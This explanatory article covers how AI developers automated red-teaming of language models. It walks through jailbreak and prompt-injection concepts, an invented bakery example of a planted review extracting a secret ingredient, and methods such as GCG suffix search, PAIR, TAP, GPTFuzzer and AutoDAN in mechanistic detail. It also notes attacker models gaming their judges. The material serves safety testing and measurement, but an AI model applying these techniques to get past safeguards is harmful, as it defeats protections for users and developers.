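# How frontier AI developers turned academic jailbreak research into continuous automated red-teaming

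## What is automated red-teaming, and what are the parts of a pipeline?

Automated red-teaming means using software, usually one or more language models, to attack an AI system on its owner's behalf and find its failures before real attackers do. The targets are mostly chat models, which answer a user's messages, and agents, which can also read web pages, run code or send email. People first did this work by hand and still do, but since 2022 the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have automated a growing part of the search for failures.

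### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text will continue almost anything, including harmful text, so developers add safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this in two stages. In the first, supervised stage, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. For a dangerous request, the good answer has traditionally been a refusal. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them against a written policy, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

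This kind of training teaches a model to answer some requests and refuse others, but rewording a request can change which it does. Yuan and colleagues used two phrasings to ask OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical data about igniting a fireworks material. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it rewards answers during training. One grader scores an answer's safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a safe, general answer can get a higher reward than a flat refusal. In OpenAI's own controlled comparison, the change improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. It also made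 red-teaming a little harder, because red-teamers can no longer assume an attack worked just because the model didn't refuse.

The standard explanation of why attackers can get past safety training comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text fluently and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing would violate the first two objectives. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more languages, formats and encodings than its safety training does, so the model understands some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 harmful requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Both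 models are long out of date, but the explanation has held up better. *Jailbroken* also argued that making models larger would not remove the first cause, because the conflict lies in the training objective itself.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all of a set of forbidden requests. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden help, and the harm lies in the content of the answer.

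A prompt injection is a different kind of failure, in which a model follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them. The content may be harmless. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two settings. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions of someone who ranks higher, such as the developer who built the product. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in third-party material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, file, email or tool output, and the user is usually the victim. OpenAI trains its models on a ranking of sources (system, developer, user, tool output) and expects them to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

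Disguising a request for weapon-making instructions as fiction is a jailbreak. A customer who talks a shop's AI assistant into ignoring the shop's rules is using direct prompt injection. If text on a web page makes an agent forward its user's mail, the injection is indirect.

### Red-teaming by hand

The best-documented early red-teaming effort is Anthropic's, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At each turn of the conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which also gave Anthropic training data. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The project produced 38,961 attacks.

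Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, pay for the whole dataset would have come to about $58,000 to $74,000, which is not much for a company training large models. But the exercise has to be repeated for each new model, and spending more produces more attacks, not necessarily different ones. About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks. Some workers filled in a template over and over because they were paid by the task. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also privately found a class of role-play attacks that the released data lacked.

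People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers re-read 1,000 of the transcripts, the agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49. Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual work "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale and suggested comparing it with automation.

### One test case through the pipeline

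A red-teaming pipeline has six parts: goals, an attack generator, a target, a judge, triage of the findings, and a fix followed by a retest. An invented example shows what each part does. A bakery runs an ordering assistant on a chat model. The bakery's instructions name the secret ingredient in its cinnamon buns, cardamom, and forbid the model to reveal it. When a customer asks what people think of the buns, the assistant reads the reviews on the bakery's website and summarizes them.

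The goal here is to use a customer review to make the assistant reveal the ingredient. Each goal needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, change and try, and what counts as success. In this example, the attacker can post one review and read the assistant's replies but can't change the bakery's instructions, and succeeds if a reply tells the customer what is in the buns. The list of goals also limits coverage, which is the share of a stated space of harms, techniques or settings that testing has reached. If no goal concerns false statements about allergens, for example, the pipeline will find them only by luck.

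Next the attack generator writes a review. In most current systems the generator is an attacker model, which is a language model prompted or trained to write attacks, though some generators are search algorithms that change a text piece by piece. The generator sees the assistant's reply and revises the review. If it revises in response to the particular defence it faces, the attack is adaptive. Adaptive attacks are the main concern because a real attacker would also keep trying after the first failure. The pipeline should also check at this stage that the generator followed the rules. An attack that works only because the generator rewrote the bakery's own instructions doesn't count as a finding, and Wallace and colleagues' system gives such attempts no reward.

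The target is the whole assistant that customers use, which consists of the model, the bakery's instructions and any classifier safeguard. A classifier safeguard is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The pipeline plants the review, submits the customer's question and records the reply.

A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The simplest judge would search the reply for the word "cardamom", but it would wrongly report a success whenever the assistant recommended the bakery's cardamom loaf. A language model with a written criterion ("does the reply reveal what is in the buns?") would do better but cost more.

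Suppose the judge flags 40 replies. Triage turns these into findings. A person or another program throws out eight that were about the loaf, reruns the other 32 to see whether they work again, and notices that 30 of them use the same trick. That leaves two problems, which someone ranks by severity and sends to whoever can repair them. The number of problems can be much smaller than the number of flagged replies, and the gap depends on attack diversity, which is how much the attacks differ from one another.

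The last part of the pipeline is fixing the weakness and retesting. The model's developer can train the model on the successful attacks so that it learns to resist them, which is called adversarial training, or add a classifier to block them. The bakery could also remove the ingredient from the instructions, and a simple fix like this is often the right one. For the retest, the generator has to produce new attacks, because replaying the old reviews shows only that those reviews no longer work. The retest also has to include ordinary customers' requests, because a fix can cause over-refusal, where the assistant blocks legitimate requests, for example by declining to summarise any reviews.

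Academic pipelines often cover only part of this process. The pipeline in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from curated seed prompts, uses a model to mutate them, scores the responses with several detectors and produces a ranked report. It does not include repairing the vulnerabilities it finds. The search must cover all six of the paper's threat categories and maintain a minimum level of variety, so that it doesn't just collect variants of one jailbreak. Wei, Chen and colleagues, evaluating their own system, report that it found 47 validated vulnerabilities in a single open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, while manual experts found 12 with the same number of queries.

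The developers' version is continuous because the last part of the pipeline feeds the first. A one-off exercise ends with a list of faults in a model that its developer will replace within months. In a continuous system, each new model goes through the attack stage and the successful attacks are used to train the next model, so the attacker has to find new ones that work despite that training. OpenAI has gone some way towards this. Wallace and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the company had used progressively stronger attacker models in training every successive production model since GPT-5.2. The cycle they describe is tied to model releases, which is a weaker sense of "continuous" than attacking around the clock.

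### Two readings of attack success rate

Red-teaming results usually appear as an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds.

If each of 10 test cases gets 100 attempts and 10 attempts succeed in total, the success rate per attempt is 1%, but the share of test cases with at least one success can range from 10%, if all the successes fall in one test case, to 100%, if each test case has one.

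| Where the 10 successes fall | ASR per attempt | ASR per test case |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of the 10 cases | 1% | 100% |
| Two in each of 5 cases | 1% | 50% |
| All ten in a single case | 1% | 10% |

If each attempt at a case succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392.

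The inventors of one jailbreak method reported a success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, against 31% for a rival called GCG. But they had drawn 392 replies to each request for their own method and kept the most promising one, while drawing only one reply for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no jailbreak at all. They gave the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with the randomness of its output set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, under a similar though not identical judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

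Whether the success rate per test case or per attempt better reflects the danger depends on the attack. If an attacker can retry without penalty and needs to succeed only once, the rate per test case is more relevant. The rate per attempt is a better guide when each failure risks a banned account, or when the attack is a web page that an agent will read only once. Readers can't judge the danger in either situation from a success rate reported without the number of attempts.

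### What a judge's mistakes do to the figures

Both readings take the judge at its word. If α is the true success rate per attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a study should expect to measure is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly flags.

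If the target never fails in any of the 1,000 attempts above, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate will still report about 10 successes, or 1% per attempt. Scattered at random over the 10 test cases, those false positives will affect about six of them, so the measured success rate per test case will be about 63% for a system that nobody has broken. If the true success rate is 1% per attempt and the judge misses no real successes, the measured rate will be about 2%. Real errors are less evenly scattered, because a judge tends to misclassify the same kind of reply repeatedly, but more attempts per case still mean more chances for a false positive to count as a break.

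A false-positive rate of 1% would be very good for an automated judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets, and the best had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second dataset contains no outright refusals, so it is harder to judge than a typical set of replies. On that dataset, only 65% of the successes reported by one widely used judge were real. Judges also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three general chat models as judges on 596 labelled replies and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the true successes.

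Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one attack. A human annotator put the success rates at 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to rank the models. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge made the older model look more vulnerable, though not by a statistically reliable margin. Another made the newer one look more vulnerable, partly by flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 23 of which did not define harm.

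Judge errors distort results most for attacks that rely on repeated sampling. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit of replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful, including replies to an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered tries at each request. In the paper's leading example, that attack had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged successes that are real. The correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as harmless. The title also overstates the result, because the four other judges that did little better than chance were tested only on replies the first judge had flagged, which are harder to classify. Testers can easily follow the paper's advice to collect several flagged replies for each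 test case before calling it broken, and to have people check enough of them to know how often the judge is wrong.

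## Which published attack methods did the pipelines grow from?

The attack generators that developers use today build on a small group of papers published between February 2022 and February 2024. Staff at DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group wrote or co-wrote several of them, so the common label "academic" fits how the work was published better than who employed the researchers. Each paper treats red-teaming as a search, but the methods differ in what they search for, how they get from one attempt to the next, and how much access to the target they need.

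A black-box method only sends inputs to the target model and reads its outputs, as any customer can. A white-box method also reads the model's internal calculations, which requires a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training. Most of the success rates in these papers are shares of test cases, not of attempts. Developers have since replaced nearly all the target models, so the figures are now of historical interest.

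### A language model that writes test cases

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model instead of people to write test questions. All nine authors worked at DeepMind, and Perez was also at New York University. They were looking for questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Another copy of Gopher wrote the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model flagged the offensive answers. The method needs only black-box access to the chatbot.

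The researchers generated the first questions by giving Gopher a one-line prompt that asked for a list of questions to ask someone. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and the judge flagged the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

They then used the results to write harder questions. One method put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, chosen with probability proportional to *e*^(10*r*), where *r* is the judge's estimate of the chance that the reply was offensive. A question that scored 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.5. The researchers also trained the question-writer directly on its successes, and finally trained it with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of offensive replies above 40%. But 78% of the questions from this last version contained the same word, because the question-writer had converged on one hypothetical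 question that worked. This narrowing to a few kinds of attack is called mode collapse.

Perez and colleagues concluded that human attackers and Gopher find different failures. People tended to provoke the chatbot, while Gopher more often produced harmless-looking questions that still drew offensive replies. In a set of questions that paid adversaries had written for an earlier project, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's questions with the simple prompt and at most 19% with reinforcement learning.

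The method can find only failures that its judge can detect, and the generator rarely produces questions about subjects that were rare in its training data. It also doesn't try to get help with a particular forbidden task, so if the target refuses to answer, the generator moves on. That was enough to test the Gopher chatbot, which had a written prompt to guide its behaviour but no training in refusal. Testing models that had learned to refuse required attacks that would start from a specific request and keep trying to get an answer.

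### Searching for a suffix with gradients

The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch's AI centre. GCG takes a request that the model refuses and searches for a suffix, a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request.

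A search like this needs to know whether a failed attempt came close, and a refusal doesn't show that. GCG gets the information from probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers wrote an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, then measured how likely the model was to begin its reply that way. If *x* is the request plus the suffix and *y* is the desired opening, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_H, the quantity to minimise is the loss

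L(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

At a loss of 7, the model would produce the opening about once in 1,100 tries, and at a loss of 0.1 it would do so about 90% of the time. GCG relies on the fact that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer. The opening has to restate the request because otherwise the search could find a suffix that changes the subject and gets the model to agree to something else.

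The suffix in the main experiments was 20 tokens long. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of the suffix, too many to try at every step. GCG therefore repeats this loop:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would help, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
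2. It picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get the true loss.
3. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

After 500 rounds, GCG has tested 256,000 versions of the suffix. To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They could sum the losses from several models in the same way.

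Computing the gradients requires access to the model's weights. One suffix optimised on 25 requests to Llama 2 7B chat also worked on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model. More surprisingly, suffixes optimised on open models sometimes worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. Across 388 requests, at least one of four suffixes worked on 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. One of the four was made by joining the other three, none of which exceeded 47.4% on GPT-3.5 or 34.5% on GPT-4 by itself. The researchers sent their preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

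Running GCG's search for longer could make a suffix less effective on other models, because the suffix became too specialised to the models it was optimised on. Part of GCG's success against OpenAI's models may also have come from the choice of Vicuna as an open model to optimise on, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

The early success rates also depended on a crude test. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach as GCG's inventors, which counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, even if the reply was nonsense.

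The suffixes also looked like gibberish, which made them easy to filter. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and rejects it if the score is too high. In one later test, such a filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 45% to zero.

### An attacker model that revises its prompts

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a language model to write attack prompts that are readable rather than gibberish. The goal is to get the target model to produce the content a particular request asks for. Chao, Robey and four colleagues, all at the University of Pennsylvania, described the method in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023).

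In each round, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, writes down what to improve, and tries again. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones. Chao and colleagues found that many short attempts worked better than a few long ones, so they ran 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request. They gave the attacker model one of three starting strategies, based on logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play.

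PAIR needs only black-box access. In the July 2024 version of the paper, it succeeded on 88 of 100 requests to Vicuna, 73 to Gemini Pro and 48 to GPT-4, but only 4 to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2.1. The researchers judged success with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, because it flagged only 7% of harmless replies in a comparison with human experts. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so the true success rates may have been higher.

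PAIR's efficiency figures are less impressive than the paper's title suggests, because they leave out the requests on which it failed. Against Claude Instant 1.2, PAIR used 13.7 queries per success but succeeded only three times in 100. If the other 97 requests each used all 90 queries allowed, the whole run took about 8,800 queries, or roughly 2,900 per success. The same calculation for Vicuna gives 22 queries per success instead of the published 10. PAIR still needed far fewer queries than GCG, which had a budget of about 256,000 for each request.

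Two months later, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a branching search with the name Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. The authors came from Yale, Google Research and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. TAP has the same objective as PAIR and needs the same access. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in play.
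2. An evaluator model throws out variations that no longer ask for the same thing, before they use up a query.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If nothing scored 10, the ten best prompts go through to the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests to GPT-4, averaging 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 60% and averaged 39.6. The researchers then removed parts of TAP to see which ones mattered. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for having fewer attempts. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the rate fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled, probably because off-topic prompts took up some of the ten places.

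TAP had much the same weaknesses as PAIR. It succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG, and it needed about 116 queries per request to reach a 60% success rate on Claude 3 Opus. Its judge was GPT-4, which had wrongly flagged 16% of harmless replies in the Pennsylvania group's comparison. Both methods also depend on the attacker model generating a prompt that works, and they discard each search when it ends.

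### Mutating prompts that people wrote

By 2023, users had posted many working jailbreaks online. Two groups used these as raw material for an automated search.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), at Northwestern University and Ant Group, based *GPTFUZZER* on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. They started by observing that a jailbreak template OpenAI had apparently blocked in a ChatGPT update worked again after they added some text to the beginning. A template here is a prompt with a gap for any forbidden question, so the goal is to find one that works for many questions.

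GPTFuzzer needs only black-box access to its target and starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates. It picks one and asks ChatGPT to alter it in one of five ways: write something new in the same style, combine it with another template, lengthen it, shorten it or rephrase it. It then inserts a question, sends the result to the target and has a judge examine the reply. It adds templates that work to the pool and discards the rest.

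Choosing which template to alter is a trade-off between using what already works and trying something neglected. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues considered gives every template the score

*r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the system has picked it, *N* is the total number of rounds and *c* sets how much weight neglected templates get. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the system has run for 100 rounds. A template with an average reward of 0.3 that it has picked 40 times scores about 0.54, while one with a reward of 0.1 that it has picked only four times scores about 0.78, so the neglected one goes next. The researchers worried that this rule could still get stuck on the descendants of one early success. Their final version arranges the templates in a family tree, sometimes stops at an older ancestor, and gives smaller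 rewards to long lines of descent.

Reported success rates exceeded 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when the search began with templates that had failed. Templates developed on other models reached 90% against Claude 2, where PAIR and GCG almost never succeeded. However, the method relies on people for the original ideas. The search mostly tries variations on public jailbreaks, which developers may have already studied.

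*AutoDAN* (2023), by Liu, Xu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the University of Southern California and the University of California, Davis, uses human-written prompts to search for a readable prompt that minimises the same loss as GCG. The method doesn't need gradients, but it does need the probabilities that the target assigns to the agreeable opening. The researchers ran it on open models.

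AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that improves a population of jailbreak prompts over many generations. A language model creates the first generation by rewriting one well-known jailbreak in many ways. In each generation, the algorithm scores every prompt, keeps the best ones unchanged, and makes new prompts by exchanging sentences between the others and having a language model reword the results. It also gives each word the average score of the prompts it appears in, and replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms.

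AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of 520 requests to Llama 2 7B chat, compared with 45% for GCG and 2% for the original human-written prompt. The perplexity filter that reduced GCG's success rate to zero did not affect AutoDAN's. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred better, with those developed on Llama 2 working on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 17% for GCG. But AutoDAN took about 12 minutes of computing per request on a high-end graphics processor, and Liu and colleagues reported that it did poorly when Llama 2's prompt included strong safety instructions.

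### Keeping an archive of different attacks

The methods described so far either stop once they find an attack that works or keep deriving new attacks from the most successful ones. A developer who wants to fix a model needs many different attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford, made variety part of the objective.

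Rainbow Teaming is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for the best example of each type instead of the best example overall. It keeps its prompts in a grid. In the main safety experiments, the grid crossed ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack, giving 100 cells, each holding one prompt. At each step, the system takes a prompt from the grid, chooses a cell, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's harm and style. It drops the new prompt if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The new prompt replaces the current one only if its answer is more harmful.

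A very effective attack can therefore fill only its own cell and can't push out weaker attacks of other kinds, as it could in an ordinary genetic algorithm. The method needs only black-box access, and Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on the models they tested. They also found that training a model on the archive's prompts made it more resistant to further attacks of this kind.

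The designers have to choose the grid, though, so even a full archive covers only the 100 combinations they thought of.

### Attacking and retraining in rounds

*MART* (Ge and colleagues, 2023), short for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, came mainly from Meta and combined finding attacks with fixing the model. It uses one model to attack another and trains both.

In each round, the attacker model writes new prompts based on ones that worked earlier. The target answers, and separate scoring models rate the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker, so that it writes more like them in the next round. Answers that were both safe and helpful become training examples for the target. Because the method requires changing the target's weights, it is suited to the model's owner rather than an outsider.

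After four rounds, the target gave unsafe answers up to 84.7% less often and was about as helpful on ordinary requests as before. It had received only limited safety training beforehand, so it had a lot of room to improve. The method also depends on its scoring models, because if they rate a harmful answer as safe, MART trains the target to give more answers like it. Of all these methods, MART is the closest to the cycle of attack, repair and retest that developers now run, though it worked at a much smaller scale.

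### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

By early 2024 there were many attacks, and nobody could say with confidence which was best. The published results for GCG against a single model, Llama 2 7B chat, show why.

| Source of the result | How the researchers tested GCG | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One suffix for 100 new requests | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues | A separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 56% |
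| Mehrotra and colleagues, quoting the PAIR researchers | 50 requests, with GPT-4 as judge | 54% |
| Liu and colleagues | 520 requests, with a list of refusal phrases as judge | 45% |
| Chao and colleagues | 100 requests from another set, with Llama Guard as judge | 2% |

The requests, the judges and the instructions given to the target all varied, and any of them could explain part of the gap. For example, the AutoDAN experiments ran Llama 2 without its system prompt, while the PAIR experiments used the default system prompt where one was available.

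*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of GCG's inventors, was an attempt to standardise these choices. It supplies a list of 510 harmful behaviours, a classifier to judge the replies, and rules for running the test, including how long the target's replies should be. Length matters because a judge given only the first few sentences may not be able to tell a real answer from an empty promise to help. The PAIR and TAP experiments had both cut replies off at 150 tokens.

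Mazeika, Phan and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well against every model, and no defence stopped every attack. Larger models in the same family weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones. These results gave developers a reason to test with several methods, because a model that resists one may be highly vulnerable to another.

A fixed benchmark makes results comparable by keeping the questions the same, but this also limits what it can measure. Wei, Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks cover the behaviours known when they were built, while models, policies and attacks keep changing. A developer can also train on the published list, deliberately or not, and improve the score without making the model safer elsewhere. A low score on HarmBench means particular attacks failed on particular requests, and a new kind of attack could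 still succeed.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, describes a system designed to keep its set of attacks up to date automatically. One agent reads recent research, picks out new attack methods and writes working versions of them for a shared library. A second agent starts from a broad category of risk, writes test cases and chooses attacks from the library, using a record of which attacks have worked before. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Zhou and colleagues report a 20% higher success rate on HarmBench than existing approaches, with 46% less computation.

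This deals with the problem that a permanent red-teaming system's library of attacks starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. But the system finds new methods by reading what other people have published, so it would miss a good method that an attacker kept private.

### OpenAI's objections to optimisation attacks

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Red, its trained attacker model. Wallace and colleagues object that attacks using optimisation to find adversarial text take many queries, often need white-box access, and do not transfer easily to new models or settings. They still call these methods "distinct and complementary" to their own.

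The objections fit GCG well, but they fit PAIR and TAP, which are also on OpenAI's list, less well because these methods need no access to the weights and typically use a few dozen queries. The results on transfer are more mixed. Of 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4, but only six worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. GCG did worse in the same experiment, where none of the 50 suffixes it found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4.

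The need for white-box access is also a minor obstacle for a company testing its own model. GPT-Red often receives the probabilities that its target assigns to tokens, the kind of information that GCG and AutoDAN use. The number of queries and the poor transfer matter more, because a developer has to test a long series of models in many products and would have to repeat a search that takes many queries for each one.

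Wallace and colleagues also criticize earlier attacks written by language models, including the DeepMind work and MART, for using either a model that wasn't trained to attack or one trained on narrow goals in a few settings. GPT-Red keeps much of the older procedure. Like PAIR, it tries an attack, reads the target's response and revises, and like TAP, it can branch into several versions of a message. But the attacker models in PAIR and TAP never change, so they start each request with nothing learned from earlier ones.

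## How is an attacker model trained to find new attacks?

Developers can train an attacker model so that a success against one target changes how it writes later attacks. They usually use reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error training that teaches chat models which answers to give.

### Learning from rewards

Suppose the attacker in the bakery example writes eight reviews, and one of them gets the assistant to reveal the cardamom. The judge gives that review a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.125. A typical training algorithm compares each review's reward with the average. The successful review's reward is 0.875 above average, so the algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make the word choices in that review more likely. The other seven rewards are 0.125 below average, so the word choices in those reviews become slightly less likely. Over many rounds with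 different goals, the attacker improves without anyone having to show it what a good attack looks like.

The same arithmetic shows how training can go wrong. If all eight reviews fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing, so it needs a target that it can break only some of the time. The reward doesn't favour a new trick over another copy of the first, which is how DeepMind's question-writer fell into mode collapse. The attacker also learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, which may not be what breaks the target.

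### Rewarding attacks for being different

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an attempt to get more varied attacks by separating choosing goals from writing attacks. A language model first lists many goals. The attacker model then learns to write an attack for whichever goal it receives.

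Goals are easy to generate. In one prompt, the researchers gave a model two examples and asked for 200 more. They also used a model to extract goals from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to get unsafe answers. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, which is a language model. If the goal is to make an assistant urge its user to exercise every day, the judge is given the assistant's reply and the question "does this text urge daily exercise?", and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". Prompt injection needs a separate question for each goal because a general test of harmfulness would not work. Advice to exercise, for example, is a failure only if it came from an instruction hidden in something the assistant read.

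A varied list of goals doesn't stop an attacker from using one trick for all of them. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker write five attacks in a row for each goal, with the earlier ones in view, and included the difference between them in the reward:

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length.

R_success is the judge's score. R_example measures how closely the first attack resembles a sample attack for that goal, which helps keep attacks on different goals distinct. R_difference applies to the later attacks and is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier one. R_length penalises long attacks, because the attacker had been making its attacks look different simply by adding arbitrary text. The terms are multiplied, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. With the other terms at 1, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference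 gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.36.

To measure similarity, the researchers turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Two attacks with the same goal have similar embeddings because they mention the same subject, so the researchers subtracted the part of each embedding that the goals could account for, to compare only the style. If φ(*p*) is the embedding of attack *p*, and *P* projects it onto the space spanned by the goals' embeddings, then φ(*p*) − φ(*p*)*P* represents the attack's style.

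The attacker models were about the size of GPT-3.5, and their target was GPT-4 Turbo. Each success rate below is the share of attempts that succeeded, with ten attempts per goal. A higher diversity score means the attacks varied more in style.

| Attacker | Injection success | Injection style diversity | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted but not trained to attack | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
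| Trained only on a general measure of harm | not tested | not tested | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with separate goals, one attack at a time | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Trained with separate goals and the reward for new styles | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

The jailbreak results are weaker than the 79% success rate suggests, because that rate was measured with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags harmful text of any kind. When the researchers checked whether the replies met the assigned goals, the success rate was only about 3% for the attackers trained on sequences and 15% for the one trained on single attacks. The training reward averaged the moderation score and the goal score, and the attacker mostly learned to elicit text that the classifier would flag, regardless of the goal. The injection results don't have this problem, because success there was measured only by whether the goal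 was met.

Beutel and colleagues also found that results varied widely when they repeated the same training. A rival method they tested on jailbreaks averaged 69% over three runs, with a spread of ±42 percentage points.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

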